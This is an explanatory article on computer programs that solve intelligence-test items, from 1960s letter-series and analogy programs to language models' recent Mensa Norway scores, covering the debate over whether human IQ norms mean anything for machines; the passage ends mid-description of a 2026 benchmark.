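# Computer Programs That Solve Intelligence Tests: The 2016 Survey by Hernández-Orallo and Colleagues

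## The survey and the programs it compared

Since the early 1960s, researchers have written computer programs that solve problems from human intelligence tests. In 2016 Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and three colleagues surveyed every such program they could find, about thirty in all. The five came from universities in Valencia, Bamberg and Melbourne. They had noticed a sudden rise in papers about such programs and wanted to know what a program's success on an intelligence test means for the program and for the test. Their survey, *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems*, appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, and a five-page summary followed in 2017.

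### Intelligence tests and their items

An intelligence test, or IQ test, is a standardised set of problems, called items, that scores a person relative to a reference group, called the norm population. A count of right answers has no meaning without that group. On the standard version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a picture test with 60 items, average American children solve about 26 items at age 8, 40 at age 12 and 49 at age 16 (Kunda, 2020, *AI, visual imagery, and a case study*). Forty right answers are therefore a strong result for an 8-year-old and a weak one for a 16-year-old. IQ scales express the same comparison by setting the norm population's average at 100. Some early work on machines took its items from popular quiz books, and *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test* (2015) points out that many of these "IQ tests" lacked the careful norming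 of the commercial ones.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists infer a common factor, the g factor, from this pattern. A test's g loading is how strongly it correlates with that factor in a given population. Raven's matrices have one of the highest g loadings of any standard test, which helps to explain why AI researchers keep returning to them. Yang and Kunda (2023) recount in *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* that John C. Raven devised the test in the 1930s for a study of the causes of intellectual disability. The study had to test parents and children at home, at school and in noisy workplaces, and some of them could not read, so Raven made the items wordless. The standard version has five sets of twelve items, A to E, and the items get harder for people within each set and from one set to the next.

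Three kinds of test item recur in the work on machines. Series completion asks for the next element of a sequence. In the letter series *atbataatbat*, each block of three starts with *at* and the third letter alternates between *b* and *a*, so the next letter is *a*. An odd-one-out item might show a group of three circles, a group of two circles and a square, and a group of two circles and a triangle. The three circles are the odd group because the other two groups each contain a different shape.

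A matrix is a grid of figures with one missing. Suppose the top row holds a black square, a white diamond and a striped circle, and the middle row holds a striped diamond, a black circle and a white square. The bottom row holds a white circle and a striped square, and its last cell is empty. Each row must contain every shape once and every filling once, so a black diamond completes the grid. In Raven's test, the test-taker picks the missing figure from six or eight candidates.

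### What the survey found

For each program, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues examined which items it could handle, what its builders wanted from it, how general or specialised it was, and which AI techniques it used. They also looked at how the builders had compared it with people and whether the builders had studied what makes one item harder than another. Half of the papers had appeared since 2011. Very few programs took more than one kind of test, so the typical program had not become broader even though there were many more of them. Many builders seemed unaware of earlier work and repeated published ideas.

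Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found four purposes behind these programs. Some researchers used the tests as hard problems that might advance AI, and some used them to evaluate AI systems. Others studied the tests themselves, to find out what they measure and what makes an item difficult. The fourth purpose was to understand human intelligence.

These purposes call for different kinds of success. Someone who wants to advance AI will be pleased with a program that gets everything right, while a psychologist may learn more from one that does poorly on the items people find hard. The survey's authors disagreed about how well each purpose held up, but they agreed that a negative answer would be worth having. For example, if the tests turned out to be useless for evaluating machines, both psychologists and AI researchers would want to know.

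### From letter series to simulated brains

Herbert Simon and Kenneth Kotovsky published their work on letter series in 1963, aiming to explain how people solve them. Their programs looked for the length of the repeating block and then described each place in the block by simple relations, such as "same letter" or "next letter in the alphabet". Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues (2017) reprint the error rates for the 15 series in *A Computational Analysis of General Intelligence Tests for Evaluating Cognitive Development*. Only 3% of people missed *cdcdcdcd*, and none of Simon and Kotovsky's four programs did. About half of the people missed *pononmnmlmlk*, as did three of the programs. For series of intermediate difficulty, the programs' errors matched people's poorly. Three programs but only 11% of people missed *atbataatbat*, while 29% of people and none of the programs missed *qxapxbqxa*.

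The other pioneer was Thomas Evans. Evans (1964), in *A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems*, described ANALOGY, a program for items of the form "figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these?" One of the worked problems goes as follows. Figure A is a triangle with a small rectangle inside it and a dot above. In figure B the dot has gone and the rectangle stands to the left of the triangle. Figure C is a Z inside a larger closed shape, again with a dot above. There are five answers to choose from:

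1. the Z inside the larger shape, with the dot above;
2. the Z to the left of the larger shape, without the dot;
3. the Z inside the larger shape, without the dot;
4. the dot above the larger shape, without the Z;
5. the Z alone.

Evans supplied each figure as a list of coordinates, lines and arcs. The first half of the program separated the figure into its parts and worked out how they were related. To test whether a rectangle was inside a triangle, it drew a line from a point on the rectangle to the edge of the picture and counted how many times the line crossed the triangle. An odd number meant the rectangle was inside. It also looked for parts that matched across figures after a rotation, a change of size or a reflection. The two halves of the program were too big to fit in the computer's memory together, so the first half put its results on punched cards, typically 15 to 20 per problem,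 which the second half then read.

The other half finds a rule that turns A into B. It pairs the rectangle with the rectangle and the triangle with the triangle, and finds no match for the dot. The resulting rule is roughly to remove the part that was above the others and move the part that was inside its neighbour to the neighbour's left.

Next the program tests whether the rule also turns C into each answer. The step from A to B removes one part and keeps two, which rules out answer 1 (nothing removed) and answer 5 (two parts removed). For each of the other three answers, the program tries different pairings between the parts of A and the parts of C, and deletes every detail of the rule that does not hold in both cases. For answer 3, it deletes the move to the left, because the Z stays where it was. Answer 4 removes the inner part instead of the top one. For answer 2, the program keeps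 nearly the whole rule. A crude scoring function then compares the six weakened rules and selects the strongest, which belongs to answer 2. Everyone Evans had consulted also chose that answer.

Evans had not run ANALOGY on a complete test with known human scores, but he estimated that it could solve 15 to 20 of the 30 items on one such test. Median scores on that test ranged from 17 for ninth-graders to 20 for twelfth-graders, all of them preparing for college. An estimate by the program's own author is weak evidence for a comparison with schoolchildren. The method is more convincing, because the rule-finding half did not use the geometric meaning of words like "inside" and "left" and so could in principle have worked on descriptions of other things.

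Little work followed for about twenty years. Research revived in cognitive science, where Douglas Hofstadter's Copycat project, begun in the 1980s, modelled analogies between strings of letters (*abc* is to *abd* as *iijjkk* is to what?). Then in 1990 Patricia Carpenter, Marcel Just and Peter Shell studied the hardest version of Raven's matrices. They tracked test-takers' eye movements and reduced the items to five rules. An object may stay constant along a row. It may change by steady steps, such as growing or turning. Three different objects may appear in every row in a different order. The last picture may be the sum or difference of the other two. Or an object may appear in exactly two of the three pictures, which is hard to spot because the solver has to notice that something has no counterpart.

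The team's program FAIRAVEN could recognise all of these rules except the one about two out of three, and it scored like a typical college student. BETTERAVEN could recognise all of them and backtrack when the rules for two rows conflicted, and it matched the best students. Carpenter and colleagues concluded that good solvers stand out because they can keep track of several goals at once, which takes working memory.

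In 2003 two papers with opposite aims brought the subject back into AI. Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a small program to show how easily an unintelligent machine could pass IQ tests, while Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski proposed "psychometric AI", the building of machines that do well on all established tests of mental ability. The surge came after 2010 and included varied approaches. Jivko Sinapov and Alexander Stoytchev gave odd-one-out tasks to a robot, which had to rely on its own senses and movements. Kunda and two colleagues wrote programs that worked directly on the pictures of Raven's test, without verbal or symbolic descriptions. Chris Eliasmith's group built Spaun, a simulated brain of 2.5 million neurons that could do several tasks, including counting, number series and some items similar to Raven's. On certain test questions it performed comparably to some humans.

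The learning system gErl, from Martínez-Plumed's group in Valencia, is one of the few programs that attempted several item types, though it was not designed for intelligence tests. It learns general rules from examples by applying operations that the user provides. It solved 28 of 35 odd-one-out items, 35 of the 36 items in the three harder sets of Raven's standard test, and 14 of Simon and Kotovsky's 15 series. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues say that a superficial comparison of such scores with human scores is misleading, because they had given gErl the concepts it needed. For the matrices, these were essentially the five rules of Carpenter's team, and gErl could solve nothing without them.

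They were more interested in what made items difficult. The time gErl took correlated closely with the number of operations a solution had to combine (0.91 for the matrices and 0.94 for the letter series). Difficulty for humans did not follow that number. On the matrices, it seemed to depend on which concept an item required, and "two out of three" was again the one that caused trouble. So an item can be hard because the solver lacks a concept or because the solution combines many concepts, and one cannot tell which from a test score alone.

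The table below compares nine of these efforts and a model by Andrew Lovett and Kenneth Forbus that comes closest to a full account of how people solve Raven's test.

| Year | Program or builders | Items | Technique | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Simon and Kotovsky | Letter series | Repeating patterns of letter relations | Explain human solving and item difficulty |
| 1964 | ANALOGY (Evans) | Geometric analogies | Descriptions of figures, rule matching | Develop problem-solving programs |
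| 1980s | Copycat | Letter-string analogies | Many small steps, chosen partly at random | Understand analogy |
| 1990 | FAIRAVEN and BETTERAVEN | Raven's matrices (advanced) | Five built-in rules | Explain differences between solvers |
| 2003 | Sanghi and Dowe | Several types | Small purpose-built program | Show how easily a machine can pass |
| 2010 | Sinapov and Stoytchev | Odd-one-out | Robot using senses and movement | Test a robot's abilities |
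| 2012 | Spaun | Several, some like Raven's | Simulated neurons | Model the working brain |
| 2013 | Kunda and colleagues | Raven's matrices, odd-one-out | Operations on images | Study visual imagery |
| 2017 | gErl (Martínez-Plumed and colleagues) | Three types | General rule learning | Find out what the items require |
| 2017 | Lovett and Forbus, in *Modeling Visual Problem-Solving as Analogical Reasoning* | Raven's matrices (standard) | Matching of relational structure | Model human reasoning |

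### How closely a program can match people

Lovett and Forbus's model is the most likely to have improved our understanding of human thought. It is based on a general theory of analogy, in which people compare two things by lining up the relations between their parts. The model compares neighbouring pictures in a row, describes what changes, and checks whether the top two rows change in the same way. If they do, it applies the change to the bottom row and looks for the answer that fits. If the pictures don't line up, it redescribes them, for example by breaking shapes into their edges and regrouping the edges. When it can't work out an answer directly, it tries each candidate in the gap.

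The model solved 56 of the 60 items on the standard test, which puts it at the 75th percentile of adults by the 1993 American norms. Lovett and Forbus also gave the three harder sets to students at Northwestern University, and the 40 whose results they kept averaged 30 out of 36. People at this level typically get full marks on the two easy sets, which would bring the students' average to 54 out of 60, or the 61st percentile. The percentiles are less reliable than the raw scores because results on Raven's test rise over the years and the norms were old. The students may also have made less effort than people do on a real intelligence test, as Lovett and Forbus suspected.

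The model's errors are more informative than its total score. It failed on four items, all among the six hardest for people in the 1993 norms. One of these failures is weaker evidence of a match with people, because Lovett and Forbus marked the final item wrong without running it. That item requires counting loops and subtracting, which none of the model's strategies could do. People who fail an item choose various wrong answers, and the model does not predict which. It also had no trouble with some items that people find very hard.

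Lovett and Forbus then disabled the model's operations one at a time and noted which items it could no longer solve. They used the results to identify which operations each item required and to predict how hard people would find it. Items were harder for people when the model had to compare the first and last pictures in a row, keep many changing elements in mind, or regroup shapes in a way that blocked a direct answer. Their best predictions accounted for 67% of the variation in difficulty.

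I would not rely too heavily on that number, because it is based on 31 items and the two researchers reached it after swapping factors in two earlier versions that explained 48% and 63%. Still, the psychologists among the test-builders had hoped for this kind of result. The program provides a specific explanation of why one item is harder than another, which researchers can check by writing new items.

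### What the designers supplied

Even this model needed a person to redraw the items in PowerPoint and divide each picture into objects before it could start. Kunda splits any problem-solving program into four components, which is useful for keeping track of such help. The problem definition fixes the format and what counts as an answer. Input processing converts the printed problem into a form the program can use. Domain knowledge covers the relevant concepts, such as rotation or symmetry, and the strategy is the procedure that produces an answer.

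Designers supplied different components in different programs. Evans wrote the descriptions of the figures by hand, though he thought a simple scanning program could have done it. Carpenter's team took their descriptions from what test-takers had said about the pictures, so much of the visual processing was done before FAIRAVEN began. The builders of gErl reduced every figure to a short list of its shape, size, quantity, position and type, and also supplied the concepts. In all the programs for Raven's test that Kunda knew of in 2020, the designers had provided the problem definition.

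People, at least in theory, take an intelligence test without having practised it. They work out what the pictures are about from a few words of instruction and one easy example. In 2020 Kunda therefore regarded Raven's test as solved only in a narrow sense, and still open as a test of applying existing knowledge to an unfamiliar kind of problem. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that with a purpose-built program, "it is the system developers who are solving the test problems".

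That is true of FAIRAVEN, whose rules came straight from an analysis of the items, but less true of a later experiment by Kunda's group. They took a neural network that other researchers had developed to fill in missing patches of photographs, gave it Raven's matrices with the gap left blank, and chose whichever answer looked most like what the network filled in. The network had not been trained on any line drawings. The best version got 25 of the 60 items right, about the score of an average 8-year-old, while guessing would get eight or nine. Earlier programs from the same group, which used hand-written rotations, reflections and ways of combining pictures, had reached 57.

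## The case for and against giving machines intelligence tests

The people who argued for giving machines intelligence tests accepted that a program written for one kind of test item is weak evidence of intelligence. They wanted a single program to take a whole test, or preferably many different tests.

### The case for a broad battery

The idea of giving machines intelligence tests goes back to Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI. In 1973 he complained that psychologists were studying many small pieces of human thought without anyone putting the results together. Bringsjord (2011), in *Psychometric artificial intelligence*, recounts the remedies Newell suggested. Researchers could build a complete model of how people process information, explain one hard task, such as chess, completely, or write a single program that carried out many small tasks and took in the instructions for each.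 Newell's example of the last was a program that would take a standard intelligence test such as the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS), which includes general-knowledge questions, block puzzles and jumbled picture stories.

Bringsjord and Schimanski (2003), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, turned this suggestion into a definition of the field. They first defined an agent as intelligent if and only if it excels at all established, validated tests of intelligence. (A test is validated when psychologists have evidence that it measures what they use it to measure.) They then widened the range of tests, defining psychometric AI as building systems that perform at least solidly on all established, validated tests of mental ability, including tests of creativity and mechanical skill. An examiner might ask why car makers use rubber for tyres and not plastic, or ask for a list of unusual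 uses for tin cans.

Bringsjord and Schimanski's robot, PERI, had mastered one part of the WAIS, in which the test-taker arranges coloured blocks to match a picture. Using a procedure written for block puzzles, PERI worked out the arrangement in under a second and then put the blocks together with its gripper. Other programs in the project used automated theorem proving to solve new geometric analogies and Raven's matrices. Their eventual aim was a robot that could handle whole tests that were new to it.

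Such a battery has an advantage over the usual milestones of AI: it contains dozens of different tasks, so it is harder to build a machine just to pass it. Chess and quiz shows each pose one kind of task, and a team can win by building a machine for that task alone. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, remarks that it was really the team behind IBM's Deep Blue, helped by a powerful computer, that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov.

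The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation, covers many subjects. But Bringsjord and Schimanski thought it so ambitious that nobody had made real progress on it by 2003, whereas a battery of tests splits the goal into parts and gives a clear result for each. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists other faults. To pass, a machine has to fake typing errors and hide its skill at arithmetic, and the result depends on who the judges are. One judge took a human for a machine because "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare".

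As early as 1987, critics had also objected that a machine would need special preparation for each task on an IQ test, because nobody could explain a new task to it in conversation. Bringsjord answers that this is true only of narrow tests. The WAIS has a part that the examiner conducts in ordinary conversation, and a machine that could not converse would fail it.

Psychologists made a similar case after IBM's program Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Detterman (2011), in *A challenge to Watson*, offered to have experts on human intelligence assemble a unique battery of tests that would give a computer an actual IQ score. At the easier of the challenge's two levels, programmers could supply data and procedures after seeing the types of test. At the harder level, they had to supply every procedure without seeing the types, and only a computer that passed this level would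 count as truly intelligent. The harder level addresses the problem of designers' help, since programmers can't write a routine for a type of item they don't know about.

### A program of 960 lines

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) replied in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* that Pritika Sanghi had taken up the challenge eight years before Detterman issued it. Her program was a third-year undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester. Sanghi and Dowe describe it in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* as about 960 lines of Perl code, with a list of 25,143 words.

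Sanghi and Dowe noticed that popular IQ tests kept using the same few types of question. Their program recognises a type by its keywords. If a question contains "insert", "what" or "which" together with "number", "digit", "sequence" or "series", the program treats it as a series to complete. It then checks the series against the patterns that test-writers use most, such as arithmetic and geometric progressions, squares, cubes and Fibonacci numbers.

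Suppose a program is given the question "Insert the next number in the sequence: 3 6 12 24". It uses the keywords "insert" and "number" to identify a series item, and the digits to tell that the series contains numbers, not letters. The differences between neighbours are 3, 6 and 12, so this is not an arithmetic progression, where the difference stays the same. Each number is twice the one before it, so the series is a geometric progression and the answer is 2 × 24 = 48. If the same question were asked in words that were not on the program's keyword list, the program would fail to answer it.

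The program could also solve one kind of word puzzle. In *wi..nt*, the test-taker must find two letters that complete the first word and start the second. The program searches its word list for four-letter words that begin with *wi* and checks whether the last two letters also form a word with *nt*. The letters *de* work, because they make *wide* and *dent*. *Re* and *se* also work, which shows how loosely some of these items were written. A person first had to retype the puzzle as *2-wi-nt* because the program could not read it as printed. Sanghi and Dowe say they reformatted most of the questions in some way.

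That was nearly all the program could do. Sanghi and Dowe sketched methods for seven other types of item but had not implemented them: a number missing from the middle of a series, matrices of numbers, directions, comparisons ("A is taller than B"), pictures, odd-one-out and codes. For each multiple-choice item the program could not attempt, they gave it 1/n of a point, where n was the number of options, because random guessing earns that on average. Thirty unattempted picture items with six options each would thus add five points to the raw score.

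The table gives the scores on all twelve tests, with the human averages that Sanghi and Dowe list.

| Test | Program's IQ score | Human average |
|---|---|---|
| A.C.E. | 108 | 100 |
| Eysenck, tests 1 to 8 | 107.5, 107.5, 101, 103.25, 107.5, 95, 112.5, 110 | 90–110 |
| I.Q. Test Labs | 59 | 80–120 |
| Testedich.de | 84 | 100 |
| I.Q. test from Norway | 60 | 100 |

The program's average score is 96.27, close to the human average of 100, but only one of the twelve individual scores, a 95, is near that average. The nine highest scores average about 106 and the other three about 68. Eight of the nine are from tests written by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, so the overall average largely reflects how well the program suited his questions. Counting those eight tests as one source lowers the average to about 83.

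Sanghi and Dowe knew that their program did well on tests that concentrated on mathematics and patterns, and badly on those where general knowledge and language mattered. They had also written that a program should not be specific to one test, since it would be abnormal to score over 120 on one and under 50 on another. Their program's scores ranged from 59 to 112.5, on a scale where about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

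The program showed that a few rules for series and words, plus credit for guessing, can produce a score slightly above 100 on a popular IQ test. It did not have an average IQ in any ordinary sense, but the result is enough for Sanghi and Dowe's purpose, because nobody would call those rules intelligent. They argued that an IQ test is easier to pass than a Turing test because it takes less intelligence to conduct. An IQ examiner reads out questions with known answers and ignores what the test-taker said before, while the judge in a Turing test can follow up on any reply.

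In the "big switch approach", as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call it, a small program recognises the type of problem and hands it to a highly specialised routine. Legg and Hutter explain that this undermines the test because a computer may be only a collection of routines for common IQ questions and "next to useless" at anything else, whereas an examiner can safely assume that a person is more than that.

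Dowe and Hernández-Orallo grant that the program may have met only the easier level of Detterman's challenge, but point out that it passed tests it had not seen. Those tests contained new questions of familiar types, while Detterman's harder level was about unfamiliar types. The program would fail on those, as Sanghi and Dowe said themselves, whereas a person can understand most of the questions on almost any IQ test.

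### Why human scores may not carry over

The Perl program shows that certain tests are easy to beat. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo wanted a more general conclusion, that IQ tests are the wrong instrument for machines even when nobody has written a program to beat them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who design tests for humans take for granted abilities that nearly all humans share.
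2. Machines have no norm population.
3. The g loadings and item difficulties measured on people therefore need not hold for machines.
4. A machine may fail easy items and pass hard ones, so its total score is difficult to interpret.

The point about shared abilities is convincing. A psychologist testing adults does not check whether they can see the page, understand what a question is or keep trying when they get no feedback. Tests for small children and for people with intellectual disabilities do check some of these things, and psychologists who test animals use rewards because they can't give instructions. They may also rely on an animal's drives. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) describes a test of whether chicks understand that a hidden object still exists, which works because chicks become attached to particular objects. An AI system has no such attachment, so the test would not work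 on it. The Perl program could not even take in its questions until someone retyped them.

The tests could still be useful for machines if researchers checked the missing abilities separately, since they cannot infer those abilities from a high score as they do with people. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) goes further. It argues that an IQ test measures how much human intelligence a person has, but with a machine we first need to know whether it has any. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo were less dismissive. They thought some IQ tests were better than anything AI researchers had developed for evaluating machines, though still not good enough.

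An IQ score has no meaning without a norm population, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo call the notion of an average machine "ridiculous". Machines do not form a species, and a machine can behave in any way a programmer can specify. Anyone could change the "average" by making a million copies of one program. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) raises the same objection, that it is unclear which machines to average over.

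One solution is to keep the human norms, as Sanghi and Dowe did and Detterman proposed. It is meaningful to say that a machine answered as many items as an average adult. Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid (2015), in *Can machine intelligence be measured in the same way as human intelligence?*, object that this breaks down at the extremes, where nobody knows what an IQ of 20 or 524 would mean for a machine. That objection has little force against scores near 100, but we still don't know what else a machine with such a score can do, which makes the g loadings relevant.

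A g loading is a correlation measured in a particular population. People who do well on Raven's matrices tend to be good at reasoning about unfamiliar problems in general. Psychologists rely on that link when they give someone the matrices, but *Evaluating AI Evaluation* points out that it is valid only for test-takers from the same population, namely humans. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo considered a possible defence, that specialised machines will master tasks with low g loadings while tasks with high loadings remain a sign of real intelligence. Arithmetic fits this idea, since machines do it well and its loading is relatively low. Series completion does not, because its loading is very high and small programs can do it. Reading distorted letters does not fit either. People do it without thinking, so its loading is presumably very low, yet it was still hard for machines in 2012.

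These examples are enough to refute the defence, though the figure for distorted letters is presumed rather than measured. They do not prove that machines have no g factor, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo say only that it is unclear whether one exists. Someone could give a set of machines the same tests and calculate the correlations, but the result would describe only that set and might soon be out of date because the machines people build change so quickly.

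The order of difficulty can also differ between people and programs. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo observe that a programmer could deliberately write a machine that fails the easy items and solves the hard ones. That example is contrived, but most of Simon and Kotovsky's actual programs failed a letter series that few people missed, and all of them solved one that people found harder. A middling score on Raven's test usually means that a person solved most of the easier items and few of the harder ones, but we can't assume the same about a program.

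Nor can researchers assume that human norms are uninformative about a machine. Lovett and Forbus's model failed only on items that people find very hard, so human difficulty was a fairly good guide to which items it would fail. The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the paper's title suggests. To find out whether human norms are informative about a particular machine, researchers have to look at which items it fails and what else it can do. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo preferred to derive difficulty from theory, without reference to any population.

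### The arms race over harder tests

Supporters of testing can reply that the Perl program should be given a more varied battery, since most of the WAIS would have been beyond it. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concede this and are certain that Detterman's experts could devise tests that an average person would pass and the program would fail. They expect programmers to respond with a better program, the experts with a harder battery, and so on.

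They compare choosing test items that machines fail to designing CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs. A CAPTCHA is basically any task that an average person finds easy and current computers cannot do, such as reading distorted letters. When programs learn to solve one kind, websites have to switch to another, and by then some brilliant people struggle with it too. Nobody regards a CAPTCHA as an intelligence test. If experts pick items because machines fail them, the battery will distinguish people only from the machines of that year, and the experts will have to keep changing it as machines improve. Bringsjord and Schimanski had themselves suggested using tests that machines fail to keep bots out of online polls.

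Besold and colleagues asked Detterman what criteria the experts would use to choose the items, and whether they would be tempted to look for a battery harder for machines once a machine had passed. Psychometric AI avoids this choice by requiring every established test, but that is a strange standard. Stephen Hawking would have done poorly on some of those tests. Results on others, such as reaction time tests, are related to intelligence in people but are not evidence of it in a machine.

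The comparison with CAPTCHAs is a valid objection to items that experts choose because machines fail them, but not to a battery chosen for its breadth before the experts see any machine's results. Detterman's proposal did not require them to target machines' weaknesses. Psychologists keep some human tests secret so that people can't practise on them, so the need to replace items is not a fault in itself. But people gain only a limited amount from practice, whereas a programmer who knows the type of item can write a routine that solves nearly all items of that type. For machines, the experts would therefore have to keep the types secret as well as the items, as Detterman required at his harder level.

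If people easily solve test items that a machine cannot, the machine lacks something that people have, even if the battery was designed to defeat machines. Passing such a battery would show much less, as when a bot breaks a difficult CAPTCHA.

### The survey's position

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues did not settle the dispute, and they acknowledged that they may disagree on some of the issues. Among them, Dowe had helped write the paper on the Perl program, and Schmid and Siebers had built a program for number series. The group agreed that comparing a machine's overall score with people's is not very informative and can be unfair, because people are general-purpose systems and most of the programs could solve only one kind of problem. They also found little sign that AI researchers were changing how they evaluated their systems, even though more programs were taking intelligence tests.

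Hernández-Orallo and colleagues replied to Detterman that intelligence tests could be useful for evaluating AI under certain conditions. The battery would need many different kinds of problem, so that a program could no longer pass easily by using a big switch, and researchers would have to keep producing new items instead of relying on a fixed collection. They also wanted the items to vary in presentation and difficulty. Few of the programs in the survey had taken a test like this.

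## What a high score means when the test-taker is a general model

In 2016 Hernández-Orallo and his co-authors concluded that AI had no general techniques for handling many kinds of problem at once. That is no longer true, because a single language model can now attempt verbal, numerical and picture items without anyone writing a routine for each type.

The change was already visible in March 2023, when a Finnish psychologist gave ChatGPT the verbal part of the Wechsler scale, the test Newell had suggested fifty years earlier. Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered* recounts that the psychologist copied the questions into the chat. The Chinese news portal NetEase (网易), in *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了* (2026), puts ChatGPT's verbal IQ at 155. Yet ChatGPT could not name the father of Sebastian's children, and it could not attempt the nonverbal part.

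Some of the older objections do not apply to general models. Sanghi and Dowe's Perl program failed when a question lacked the keywords it looked for, while a language model can handle new wording and take instructions in conversation. A language model is also useful for things other than IQ questions, so the complaint about the big switch approach does not apply. The objections about norms, leaked items and the order of difficulty do not depend on how the program works, and they still need to be checked against results.

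### From descriptions to pictures

The longest public record comes from Maxim Lott, an American journalist who began giving chatbots an online test from Mensa Norway, the Norwegian branch of a society for people with high IQs, in early 2024. The test has 35 matrix items with six options each, a 25-minute time limit and no penalty for wrong answers. The chatbots failed when they had to work from the pictures, but Lott noticed that GPT-4 sometimes reasoned correctly about a picture it had misread.

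Lott described every item on the Mensa Norway test in words, precisely enough that a smart blind person could in theory have drawn it. According to *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024), GPT-4 averaged 13 right answers over two attempts, which gives an IQ of 85, the lowest score Mensa Norway reports. Lott extended the scale below 85 by subtracting three points for each additional item missed. One model got six items right and scored 64, about what random guessing earns. Claude 3 scored highest, at just over 100.

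A person had already done the visual processing in these descriptions, which gave the models the same kind of help that Lovett and Forbus's program had needed. The help still made a large difference a year later, in April 2025, when CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* listed OpenAI's o1 Pro at 122 working from descriptions and 86 working from images.

It has since stopped mattering for the best models. Lott's website, *Tracking AI*, now covers more than 30 models, some of which are given descriptions of the items and others images. Each model's score is the average of its last seven runs. NetEase reported that in September 2026 two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and the version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that works from the images, answered all 35 items correctly in all seven runs.

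### Beyond the top of the scale

Lott converts a perfect result to an IQ of 151, although Mensa Norway reports people's scores only up to 145. The conversion appears to be linear, since the scores above all fit the formula 46 + 3 × (number of right answers). The formula gives 85 for 13 right answers and reaches 145 at 33, then continues to 148 for 34 and 151 for 35.

An IQ expresses how rare a result is in the norm population. On the usual scale, about one person in 3,000 scores 151 or more, so a perfect result corresponds to 151 only if about one person in 3,000 would get all 35 items right. If one in 500 would, it corresponds to about 143, and if only one in 20,000 would, to about 158. To find out, someone would have to give the test to tens of thousands of people under the same conditions, because extending the line from lower scores assumes how rare a perfect result is.

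The maximum score is 35, so the test cannot rank the two perfect models or measure any improvement in their successors. The models also work under different conditions from a person, who has a 25-minute time limit. We can safely say, without assigning an IQ, that they answered every item correctly, which very few people do.

Even so, the human scale remains popular. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* describes a startup project that assigns estimated IQs to more than 50 models and plots them on a bell curve. Some users found the charts helpful, while researchers and commentators called the framework misleading. The bell curve shows how scores vary among people, and a model's place on it does not show how models vary.

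One alternative is to measure difficulty without any population, as Hernández-Orallo (2026) does for series completion in *Artificiality's First Exam*. In the series "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", for example, the rule is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy", so Albania comes next.

A small language model estimates, in bits, how improbable a short description of the rule is, given the terms shown. The item's difficulty is this number plus the logarithm of the number of steps the model takes to apply the rule. Each extra bit of difficulty doubles the work of finding the rule by search.

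Twelve language models took the test, and they did worse on items with more bits (a correlation of −0.79). The scale therefore predicted difficulty for machines without using human norms, and it extends to items that none of the models could solve. But the scale depends on which small model is used, because one with different knowledge would assign different numbers of bits.

### Published and unpublished items

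The Mensa Norway test is public, so its items or answers may be in a model's training data. This is called contamination, and it can let a model answer from memory instead of reasoning. To check for it, Lott's project made a second test and kept it off the internet. According to *AI took a huge leap in IQ*, the designers meant the second test to be as difficult as the Mensa test.

OpenAI's o1 scored 120 on the public test when it came out in September 2024. The newsletter What's brewing in AI noted that every model did worse on the unpublished test, though o1 kept a large lead. The table shows results that CryptoSlate reported for both tests in April 2025.

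| Model | Public test | Unpublished test |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 136 | 116 |
| o1 Pro, from descriptions | 122 | 107 |
| o1 Pro, from images | 86 | 97 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 106 | 97 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 64 |

If the two tests are equally hard, contamination would explain o3's 20-point drop. The unpublished test could instead be harder, but then o1 Pro should also have lost points when it worked from images, and it gained 11. That gain could be chance, since the scores were reported without error margins, or the new pictures may have been easier to read. The gaps are reasonable evidence that public scores were too high in 2025, but they vary too much to estimate the excess.

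Contamination does not explain the rise in scores since then. In July 2026 several versions of GPT-5.6, including those that worked from images, scored 136 on the unpublished test, and Claude Fable 5 scored 130. ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新* (2026) reported that no earlier model had passed 130 on it. GPT-5.6 thus did as well on unpublished items as o3 had done on public ones 15 months earlier.

The unpublished test cannot rule out practice, because its items are new but of a familiar type, and developers may have trained their models on similar puzzles. CryptoSlate reports that the people behind Tracking AI acknowledge this. Each run also sends the items to the companies whose models are being tested, so the items are not strictly secret. GPT-5.6's score of 136 shows that it can solve new matrices, but Detterman's harder challenge would require types of items that developers had never seen.

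### Easy questions and hard ones

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo warned that a machine might fail easy items and solve hard ones. This has mostly not happened on the Mensa test, where the items get harder for both people and models as the test goes on. NetEase reports that almost every model on Tracking AI solved the first ten items, while only five solved item 35 and two solved item 33. How hard an item is for people predicts the models' errors well here, as it did for Lovett and Forbus's program.

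The warning holds up better for tasks outside the test. In November 2026, a team at Google published a benchmark of questions that people find easy. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested how consistently models get such questions right. They wrote 544 prompts in families of four, each with an original question and three variations that change the wording, the objects or the layout. They gave the prompts to 18 models several times.

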